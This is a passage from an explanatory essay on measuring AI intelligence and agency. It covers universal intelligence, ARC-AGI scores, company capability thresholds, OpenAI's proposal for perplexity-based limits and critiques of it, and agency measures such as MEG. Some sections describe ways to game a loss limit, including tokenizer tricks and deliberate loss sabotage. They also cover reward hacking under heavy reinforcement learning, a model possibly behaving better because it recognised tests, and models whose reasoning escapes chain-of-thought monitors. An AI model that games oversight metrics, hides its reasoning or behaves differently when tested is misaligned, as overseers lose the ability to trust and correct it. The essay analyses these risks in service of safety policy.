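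One agent would rank above another on every choice of machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments, since there is always one that rewards exactly the choices the weaker agent makes. Some choice of weights can therefore, in principle, reverse any ranking. Legg and Hutter's expectation still seems reasonable when one agent is far more capable than another across many ordinary tasks. The choice of machine matters more when two agents have different strengths, as A and B do and as today's AI systems often do.

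### Testing something that no program can compute

No program can compute K for every string, so nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system. AIXI is also uncomputable, and its planning would take an impossible amount of calculation even if K were available.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a program made of separate routines for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be useless at everything else. The uncomputable definition shows why such a score is misleading, though it doesn't provide a better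 test.

A tester could approximate the score by generating random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Replacing K with a measure that also counts running time makes the complexity computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses such a measure. Subjects predict the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, and each question is graded by its complexity (this one has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m). People have taken the test with plausible results, but it tests only prediction, not action. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the full score into a practical test. Any such test uses a finite sample of environments and a particular reference machine, so its results still depend on which machine is chosen.

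### What reward leaves out

The formula assumes that reward captures what matters. Legg and Hutter concede that the framework would become meaningless if the agent controlled its own reward, since a perfect agent could give itself the maximum. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate version would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. This would repair the definition, but someone would still have to decide what the goal system should reward.

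The score also treats all computable goals alike, apart from their complexity. An agent that is good at maximising a reward can become equally good at minimising it if someone replaces each reward r with 1 − r. A high score is therefore evidence that a system could pursue many goals well, including harmful ones, but not evidence of which goals it would pursue. Genewein and colleagues point out that the set of tasks includes every computable cooperative task, so an agent with the maximum score would be good at working with others. Such an agent might still not be inclined to cooperate.

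Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at achieving goals. They say that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Requiring a goal is less of a problem than it may seem for proposals such as the Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing aims in the world. A tester could treat its answers as actions and reward the correct ones. The score would measure the system's capability but would not be evidence that it wanted the reward.

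They apply the same standard to understanding and consciousness, which count only if they affect performance. A machine that worked from an impossibly large table of stored answers would score as highly as one that reached the same answers by reasoning. Critics who think intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers will find this unacceptable.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system may have needed enormous amounts of practice or built-in knowledge to acquire it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests built on Chollet's idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

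Legg and Hutter deliberately left the use of computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their score does reward agents that need less experience, so the two definitions agree that fast learning matters. But ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's performance against its cost per task, because ARC Prize considers solving problems efficiently to be part of intelligence, whereas cost does not affect a Legg-Hutter score.

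The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of visual puzzles that the test-taker has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. This is close to Legg and Hutter's picture of an agent in an unknown environment, although the games are a small, hand-made sample of environments.

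AI systems have now largely solved these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup preserves only the notes a model chooses to keep between moves, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its internal reasoning.

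| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result with the standard setup, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Such gaps make it hard to say what the test measures. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, which is a reason to prefer the adapter. But the standard setup treats all companies' models alike.

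Efficiency has improved as well. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In the standard setup, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium. The highest setting cost less because better plans needed fewer moves. Good results also no longer require a leading company's model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open-source model without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, with one graphics card running for nine hours. The agents tested guesses about each game's rules and wrote the confirmed and rejected ones to files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games.

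The best systems therefore learn these games at least as efficiently as people, measured by the number of actions they take. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires the same for any skill a person can acquire, and the games cover few of those skills. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Because a finite test can only sample the skills in the definition, the foundation has to replace a solved test with a harder one, though a critic could call this moving the goalposts.

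### One scale from AGI to the theoretical limit

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to place AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuum. AGI is lowest, ASI is well above it, and AIXI is the end point, which real systems can approach but never reach. The continuum gives "more intelligent" a meaning beyond the human range, where systems can no longer be ranked by comparing them with people. ASI is a region of the continuum with no sharp border.

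They say their use of the score is "not literal" and give no number for any system. Nobody knows where people belong on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might score no better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. The score also averages over all computable worlds, most of which have no practical importance. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the average to tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and someone would have to choose the tasks.

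The continuum weakly supports one forecast. Some algorithms that approximate AIXI are certain to improve with more computing power, so there is no theoretical barrier at the human level. However, the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep improving steadily. Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining, which makes a model better at predicting text (as measured by perplexity), could be a practical approximation of the predicting part of AIXI. They present this as a reason to think current methods could go far, but say the argument is incomplete.

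Even an exact score would be a poor guide to danger for a regulator. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, so even perfect performance there adds almost nothing to the score. Breaking into a power company's network would take far more than 20 bits to describe, so a system could learn to do it with almost no change in its score, just as Deep Blue's skill at chess barely affects its own. The score also omits what the system tends to do and what access people have given it, which are two of the three conditions for loss of control. A law that attaches duties to superintelligence needs a boundary that a company can check before it releases a model, whereas Genewein and colleagues can leave the boundary between AGI and ASI vague because they are comparing possible routes from one to the other.

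## Thresholds and yardsticks for superhuman capability

A limit on superintelligence needs a yardstick to measure a system's capability and a threshold, the value at which new duties begin. Researchers and companies have proposed yardsticks based on human performance, the speed of AI research, the computing power used in training and, since November 2026, how well a model predicts text.

### Scales that compare AI with people

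*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that standard. From Level 2 upwards, the paper compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is measured against people who can translate. It classes a system as narrow if it handles one well-defined kind of task, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

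| Level | Performance | Narrow example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
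| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as a Level 1 general system and define ASI as a Level 5 one. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. A system at the 90th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 20th on the rest would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it wouldn't even be Competent if "most" means 80%.

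*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the list of tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, with no points for storing long-term memories.

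The total can hide a serious weakness. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90, even though it would forget everything it learned on the job. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, penalises such gaps by combining ten scores in a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, nine scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.91 but a geometric mean of 0.79. If the last score were 0, the geometric mean would also be 0.

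One of Chojecki's ten scores measures autonomy by how many actions a system takes without interruption. An agent that stops to ask permission can therefore score lower even if it is just as capable. Chojecki also proves that an agent at one of the middle levels will become superintelligent if it improves itself fast enough. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on much the same condition.

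In the audit of AGI definitions described earlier, Aguilera Briones argues that the levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's learning efficiency are different quantities, not estimates of the same one. *Levels of AGI* uses percentiles to specify which people a system is compared with, but leaves the task list to future benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify both the people and the tasks, but weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. Neither proposal settles how much computing power or outside software a system may use, which made a large difference to the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

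These scales are also least informative about superintelligence. The ten-ability score stops at 100, so a system that can prove theorems that no mathematician can gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that matches a well-educated adult. Level 5 includes both a system slightly better than the best person and one that could outperform 20,000 experts.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raises the more basic objection that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. A system with no long-term memory could score 90 out of 100 indefinitely and still be able to break into most computer networks.

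### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks are organised by danger instead of overall ability. They commit developers to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Aguilera Briones left them out of the scored comparison because developers choose these thresholds without trying to describe or measure general intelligence.

The frameworks cover dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, but the thresholds for AI research are the most relevant to superintelligence because they are meant to detect recursive self-improvement. The 2025 versions of three frameworks each had a lower and a higher threshold:

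| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely | It can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | It can fully automate AI research: it is a superhuman research scientist, or it delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
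| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

When a model crossed a threshold, the developer mainly had to tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also required a written case that it had identified and reduced the main risks of misalignment. Google DeepMind required a safety review before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's higher threshold had the strongest consequence, because the company had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026, so a claim that a model is "below the threshold" is hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

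Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe what has happened because people used it. A model that could double the speed of research doesn't cross Google DeepMind's lower threshold if nobody uses it for research. OpenAI's measure of sustained speed has a different weakness. The company has to wait several months to confirm that progress is five times faster, and in that time it could make well over a year of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI added the "superhuman research scientist" condition as an earlier warning, but it is much harder to test.

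OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had not reached its lower threshold. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but he did not announce that a model had crossed the higher threshold. He wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce frameworks like OpenAI's as mandatory safety standards.

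Outsiders currently find such claims hard to check. Anthropic gave METR, a research nonprofit, extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

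### How text prediction measures capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed a yardstick that doesn't depend on what researchers happen to be doing with a model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next. To measure its loss, researchers show it text that it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each correct token:

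loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

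Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly a way of using the intelligence that comes from training a compressor. Predicting and compressing text are equivalent because a likely token can be stored in fewer bits than an unlikely one. For example, a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, while one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model has to capture something about what a program does to predict its next line well.

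OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on private code from its own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an internal model from November 2026 reached 0.732. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences add up over a long text, so a model with a loss 0.01 lower gives a 1,000-token passage a probability about 22,000 times higher.

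Most of the improvement came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's released models would reach that range in about five to six months at the recent rate, compared with three to four years at the earlier one.

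The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the whole trend.

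### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. Loss suits this purpose because it summarises many abilities in one number and doesn't become too easy, as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it right after pretraining, before reinforcement learning, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for.

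Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the proposal explicitly about superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable it becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The essay recommends perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

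The comparison with IQ is misleading in that an IQ score ranks a person against other people, while loss is measured without reference to people. Comparing a model's loss with human performance would not help much, because Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that even small language models of the time predicted the next token better than people did, and nobody would call those models superintelligent. To set a limit relative to people, developers would first have to establish which human-level or superhuman abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

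### The progress that loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, companies can game it, and it may push them towards riskier training.

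Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, to show what loss doesn't measure. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about his charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
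| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because OpenAI measured loss on its own private code and the companies divide text into tokens differently. The index scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one.

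The difference between GPT-4o and o3 is mostly reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason in writing before they answer. The loss barely changed, while the index rose by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz likewise notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, despite almost three years of progress between them.

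The table also partly supports Pachocki, since lower loss went with higher capability among the Claude models of 2026. But the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. METR found that since early 2026, improvement in capability scores had sped up much less than improvement in OpenAI's loss.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. He used 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so the share of progress that doesn't show up in the loss is:

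6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. If the result holds for the leading companies, freezing the loss for two years would still allow a gain of about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov says it may not hold, especially if a limit leads companies to shift effort to later training. In that case, progress at a fixed loss could speed up, and the limit would slow AI by less than half. His results were similar for code, web pages and other text, which weakens Ord's objection that a test made of code distorts the trend.

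### Tokenizers and other ways to change the number

The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer, and each company chooses its own. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting the same passage, so that each has a total loss of 100. One tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens, and the other divides it into 130:

100 / 100 = 1.0 per token

100 / 130 ≈ 0.77 per token

The second model appears much better although it predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. A company could also exploit this by using a tokenizer that produced only 80 tokens, which would raise the loss per token to 1.25.

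A simple remedy is to measure loss per character. If the passage has 400 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character, whichever tokenizer they use. Ivanov made a correction of this kind, and in reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI staff said that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for this. Developers would still have to agree on a test text that no model has seen in training.

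Other forms of gaming are harder to prevent. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Less drastic sabotage also works. If a model gives one token in a 1,000-token test a probability of e^−100, its loss rises by about 0.1, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Pachocki's danger range. An inspector who looked at the loss for each token would notice this immediately.

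Kaplan's examples are more plausible because a company could have ordinary reasons to do what they describe. Developers normally make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. If they moved this step to a later stage, the measured loss would be higher but the finished model might be just as good. They could also switch to a training method that doesn't optimise next-token prediction. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a higher one does a company almost no commercial harm. To get a worse score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests.

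Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures, unless a company sabotages it on purpose. This may be true today, when companies want to lower their loss. But a limit based on loss would give them a reason to raise it, so their behaviour before the limit is weak evidence of their behaviour after it.

### The effect of a limit on how companies train

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because such training amplifies any mistake in the rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of what the developers wanted.

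As evidence, he gives results from automated tests of misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. Four recent Claude models, from the smallest base model to the largest, scored as follows:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern fits Kaplan's view that stronger base models learn more from alignment training, but four models from one company are limited evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests. The comparison varies the strength of the base model, but Kaplan's argument also depends on the effect of adding more reinforcement learning to a small base model.

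OpenAI's main concern is the opposite risk. Its developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki reports that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, so monitors see less of how a model reaches its answers. Kaplan accepts that this happens and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier models, but replies that developers can also build monitors from the stronger base models.

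The disagreement is therefore about whether the danger from hidden reasoning in models with strong pretraining grows faster than the danger from score-chasing in models with heavy reinforcement learning. The published evidence doesn't settle this. But Kaplan's argument applies only to a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. If those measurements included capability after reinforcement learning, companies would gain much less by shifting their effort to it.

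### What a yardstick needs to support a limit

A lasting limit needs a yardstick that tracks capability even as training methods change, and the computing power used in a training run does not. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. According to the same Chinese report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for such laws to set the threshold at 10²⁵. A lower number would help for a while, but Kaplan expects that better algorithms could keep a company at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶.

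Loss tracks capability better than training compute does, but a fixed loss limit would still weaken over time. If Ivanov's estimate applies, the most capable model permitted under the limit would gain about 7 index points a year. Altman and Brockman want limits that loosen only as safety methods improve, but a fixed loss limit would loosen regardless. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to raise the minimum loss each year. They could instead limit the capability index directly, but they would have to wait until the company had finished training the model to measure it.

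The yardstick must also apply to models that companies have not released. Anthropic's internal model from November scores about 7 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model at the time. Companies use such models in their own research, so a limit that took effect only at release would miss the systems most likely to accelerate AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. A waiting period restricts companies less than a limit would, but an inspector can observe the event that starts it, and it requires no agreement on how to measure intelligence.

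Kaplan proposes combining several measurements: loss as an early warning, an index of finished models' capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how far AI has taken over AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. A company would find it harder to game all of these than any one of them. But the measurements can disagree, so the rule has to state in advance whether crossing one threshold is enough to stop work.

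Outsiders must also be able to take the measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, independent people who would work inside the company with access similar to that of staff. METR's experience suggests that access alone is not enough to inform the public, because evidence of how fast a company is progressing is often what it most wants to keep from its rivals. Labs have also agreed to develop shared safety standards under an accord with the White House, which could give a common measure some official standing.

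In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on the capability of trained models. He argues that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during the limit, and that AI could then advance suddenly once the limit ended or someone stole the methods. He prefers caps on computing power or a delay before companies deploy new models. Unlike the existing thresholds for single training runs, a cap on a company's total computing power would restrict the experiments that produce better algorithms.

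He also doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Capability measures can show when developers should stop, but whether they should be allowed to continue depends on how well people can monitor and correct the system. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In September, he reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on the existing method. A limit adopted now might therefore last much longer than the companies proposing it expect.

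## Agency: when a system counts as pursuing a goal

A capability score measures what a system can do when set a task, but not whether it chooses its actions for their effects. Most attempts to define this second property, called agency, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's account, a system has goals to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted well from the intentional stance.

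*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that picks AlphaGo's moves is much easier to describe by its goal. Physically it is a vast list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

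### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it reacts to each input and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over its possible sets of reactions.

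They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its moves could be explained as those of an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes, or those of a device, which responds only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, which gives a 99.9% probability of agency. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than 200 million times as likely under the device explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

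A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls. That result depends partly on the list of goals, which contained only the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective because it reflects what the observer already knows and considers possible.

### Whether the system would adapt

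The Bayesian comparison uses only what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, think this is a mistake, because a system can be optimal by accident, like a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions had different effects. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

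Their own example is a mouse on ice, standing between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gets the cheese with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenters swap the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will start choosing left. If a mouse that knows about the change keeps going right, its earlier success was not evidence that it was pursuing cheese.

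By this test, an installed thermostat isn't an agent, however long it runs unsupervised. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

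That conclusion applies less well to today's language models. Frieder's agents worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them, with no training on those games. A system that can do this passes a test that the thermostat fails, because it adapts to new consequences even though its weights stay fixed.

### Measuring goal-directedness: the mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure of agency called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

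Suppose a mouse faces two doors and can tell which one has cheese behind it. The observer first picks a candidate goal, getting the cheese, and then models mice that pursue it with every possible degree of competence. For each degree, the model is the most random behaviour that gets the cheese that often, so that it assumes nothing else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) With two doors, each model is just a probability of picking the cheese. The observer keeps the model that best predicts the real mouse, measures its accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choices, and subtracts the accuracy of a coin toss. If the mouse picks the cheese with probability p, the best model also uses p, and the score is:

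MEG = p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) − ln(1/2)

| How often the mouse picks the cheese | Accuracy of the best model | Accuracy of a coin toss | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The top score, 0.69 (ln 2), means that each of the mouse's choices is twice as likely under the goal as under random choice. Ten correct choices in a row are therefore 1,024 times as likely.

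In the last row of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. This is because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident as perfect success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign for worse-than-random results would distinguish the two cases.

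The score depends on the setting as well as the system, so it isn't a universal scale of agency. With four doors, a perfect mouse would score ln 4, or about 1.39, without pursuing the cheese any more strongly. The score also falls when a goal is easier to reach. In a grid test, the best possible policy scored lower as the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four, because success became weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal. Nor does a score of 0.69 show how the mouse finds the cheese. A mouse that plans and one that reflexively follows a smell make the same choices here, and an experimenter would have to change the set-up to tell them apart, as Kenton and colleagues do.

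The result also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. A system can also get a low score because it pursues something nobody has thought to measure, so a low MEG is poor evidence that a system has no goals.

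### Measurements in language models

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), observers can usually guess an animal's drives, such as hunger, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. Language models are harder to interpret because observers are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving the model a goal and measuring how well the model pursues it.

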